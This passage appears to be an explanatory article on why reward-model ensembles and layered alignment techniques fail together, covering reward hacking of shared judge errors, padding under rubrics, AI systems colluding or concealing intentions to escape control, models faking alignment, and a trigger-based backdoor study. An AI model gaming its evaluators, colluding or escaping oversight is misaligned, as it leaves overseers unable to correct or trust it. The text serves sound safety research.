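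The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two of the largest chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not. The table shows how often an even larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model.

| Reward model | Total parameters | Win rate |
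|---|---|---|
| One medium | 0.8 billion | 79.2% |
| Five medium, shared pretraining | 3.9 billion | 81.4% |
| Five medium, separate pretraining | 3.9 billion | 85.0% |
| One large | 3 billion | 85.3% |
| Five large, shared pretraining | 15 billion | 87.3% |
| Five large, separate pretraining | 15 billion | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble at both sizes. But one large reward model did as well as five medium ones that together had slightly more parameters. The five medium models had a small advantage on a test of helpful conversation, 79.2% to 77.9%. As with deep ensembles, a single larger network gave much of the same gain.

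Eisenstein and colleagues found that some errors remained in every ensemble. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded overall quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The separately pretrained members rewarded the same changes, so combining their scores did not prevent these changes.

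Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same way when answers are far from the training data. For instance, if people slightly prefer longer summaries, all the models may learn to score longer summaries higher without learning when a summary is too long.

### Why optimization finds shared errors

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the model also has to be reliable on the answers that optimization produces.

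Suppose five reward models each overrate 1% of ordinary answers independently, and a shared error makes all five overrate a further one answer in 10,000. The correlation between two models' errors is only about 0.01, and a test on 1,000 ordinary answers has a 90% chance of missing the shared error. But if a language model writes 12,500 answers, the most that Coste and colleagues used, there is a 71% chance that the shared error affects at least one of them. The system will probably choose that answer even if it ranks each answer by the lowest of its five scores. Without the shared error, the chance that all five models would overrate any of the 12,500 answers would be about one in a million.

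When a policy is optimized against an ensemble of reward models, the overlap in their errors on ordinary inputs understates the risk, because optimization favors outputs that all the models overrate. A self-driving car, by contrast, encounters conditions that defeat all its sensors only as often as they occur on the road.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the language model already sometimes produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that the rate at which the model produced a flaw, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it, predicted what training would exploit. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not.

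Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how the danger of reward hacking grows with the number of answers searched. They divided each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the judges' scores reduces only the specific part, and disagreement among the judges reveals only that part. If every judge scores an answer one point too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better, so comparing the judges cannot reveal the error.

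Let v be the variance of the error in the judges' average score. If large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, and the judges have no constant bias, the score of the best of K answers exceeds its true quality on average by at most:

√(2v ln K)

With 32 answers and an error variance of 1 per judge, this limit is 2.6 points for one judge and 1.3 for four independent judges. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.1 for four judges and 1.9 for an unlimited number. With 10,000 answers, the limit for the four correlated judges rises to 3.4.

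In a test with real judges, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true equivalent may be higher, because they measured errors against another automatic judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four share.

They also had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, then selected the highest-scoring answer to each problem. Selecting by a single judge's score gave a correct answer for about 7% of the problems on average, and selecting by the mean score of five judges gave one for 10%. A perfect selector would have reached 37%. The best single judge reached 7.5%, and the ensemble's advantage over it was small enough to be chance. Neither using the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement was significantly better than using the mean.

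### New data and incomplete criteria

Overoptimization also shrinks when developers collect new preferences on the trained model's answers and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this for four rounds, again using a larger reward model instead of people to supply the preferences. Reward models improved most when trained on the data from all rounds so far. The researchers also tried using the mean or minimum score of the reward models from every round. A small amount of overoptimization remained under every design.

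*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead searches for answers that the current reward model misjudges and adds them to its training data, which made reward models harder to exploit. Both methods add information about the answers that optimization reaches, which training more ensemble members on the old data does not do.

Reducing the compute an ensemble needs can also make its members more alike. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three separate scoring layers did about as well as three full reward models. But the three layers share the rest of the network, so they probably inherit the same errors from pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other methods that average the weights of several reward models into one.

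Even very different judges can fail together if they use the same incomplete criteria. Many developers now give judges a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should satisfy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger judges reduced exploitation but could not correct for what the rubric left out. In one case from that study, described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much less concise and somewhat less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on including particular content, so it did little to discourage padding.

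### Defense in depth

Defense in depth is the use of several safety techniques so that one can fail without causing harm. In the parallel arrangement, one working technique is enough to prevent harm. If three techniques each fail 40% of the time, all three fail 6.4% of the time if their failures are independent and 40% of the time if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether alignment techniques, which aim to keep AI systems from causing harm, are likely to fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques:

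- Human feedback, which includes training against a reward model.
- AI feedback, in which an AI judges answers by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which identifies and changes patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
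- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person divides tasks among AIs and trains a stronger AI on the combined results, repeatedly.

The table lists the conditions they considered and the techniques that might fail under each.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
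| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes harmful behavior elsewhere | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
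| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to adopt, but they also share the most failure conditions. All five conditions that could make human feedback fail could also make the other two fail, so adding them does not protect against any of those conditions. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap mainly to the shared training process, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text and then from feedback.

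Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the last condition in the table is the only one that clearly threatens both. But nobody had shown that debate works in a highly capable general system, and some techniques may be hard to combine. Scientist AI, for example, would require a different kind of training.

These are judgments about possible failures, without estimates of their likelihood. Two techniques that share a failure condition will not necessarily both fail when it occurs. Some entries are also uncertain. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

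One experiment has been cited as direct evidence that safety techniques can fail together. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have a hidden behavior that appeared only when a prompt contained a specific trigger. Three standard techniques, including training on human feedback, were not enough to remove it.

### AI systems that restrain one another

Another proposal is to run many powerful AI systems so that if one goes out of control, the others can stop it. The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* models this with n AIs whose capabilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. An AI with capability x tries to escape control with probability p(x), and it succeeds if its capability equals or exceeds the combined strength of the others.

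The result depends on how well the AIs cooperate. If they cannot cooperate at all, only the most capable AI can escape, because a stronger AI can stop any of the others. With p fixed at 5%, the risk is then 5% for any number of AIs. If p rises with capability, adding AIs increases the risk, because the most capable AI in a larger group tends to be more capable. With perfect cooperation, the other AIs' capabilities add up, and redundancy almost always reduces the risk.

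Between these extremes, the combined strength of M cooperating AIs is:

a × M⁻ᶜ × (sum of their capabilities)

Here c is the cost of cooperation and a measures whether stopping an AI is easier or harder than escaping. Suppose nine equally capable AIs try to stop a tenth, and c = 0.5. If a = 1, they can stop it even if it is up to three times as capable as each of them. If a = 0.37, the median in the post's assumptions, they can barely stop it when it is only as capable as each of them.

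The post assigns a range of plausible values to each unknown, with an average p of 5%. When the AIs' capabilities are fairly similar, it estimates with 95% confidence that the risk of an escape is at most 15% with ten AIs and at most 1% with 200. When a long period of compounding improvements has spread capabilities much further apart, a risk above 10% remains quite likely even with 200 AIs, because one may be far stronger than all the others.

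The author also posted the model on the forum LessWrong as *Redundant AI alignment*. A commenter objected that p would probably rise with capability, because a more capable AI can find more harmful actions that human supervisors miss. The commenter also pointed out that the model assumes a lot of success at alignment, since in it many superhuman AIs are already running without an immediate disaster. The author agreed that the model applies when alignment is mostly solved, and suggested a rising p as a worst case.

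The author acknowledges leaving out the possibility that several AIs might conceal their intentions and escape together. This omission is serious because copies of one system would probably share its flaws. If all the copies had the same dangerous flaw, none would be left to stop the others. A 5% chance of such a shared flaw therefore means a risk of at least 5%, however many copies there are.

### Layering with partial overlap

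Combining safety techniques can reduce failures even when the techniques do not fail independently. Suppose that in 25% of dangerous situations three techniques all fail, and in the rest each fails independently 20% of the time. Each technique then fails in 40% of dangerous situations, and all three fail together in 25.6%. This is four times the 6.4% expected if all failures were independent, but still over a third lower than the failure rate of one technique.

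A fourth technique with the same weaknesses would lower the rate only to 25.1%. One that failed half the time, but independently of the others, would lower it to 12.8%, even though it is less reliable on its own. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often favor techniques with different weaknesses over more reliable ones with the usual weaknesses. They also recommend keeping alternative methods in reserve in case conditions change.

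*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argues for layered safety techniques by analogy with engineering. Bridges have safety margins and backup supports because no bridge is indestructible, and computer security combines several defenses because a provably secure system is extremely expensive or impossible. Computer security is the closer comparison because attackers, like optimization, search for weaknesses that the defenses share.

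Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science blog that if an early AI with general human-level abilities were misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment in time. Only one technique has to succeed, but developers have to act on its warning even when the others detect nothing. As with the smoke detectors, acting on any single alarm also means responding to more false alarms.

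A safety technique can become less useful if developers also train against it. Dung and Mai warn that using representation engineering in training might teach a model to deceive more effectively. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training, so that optimization does not directly favor behavior that passes them.
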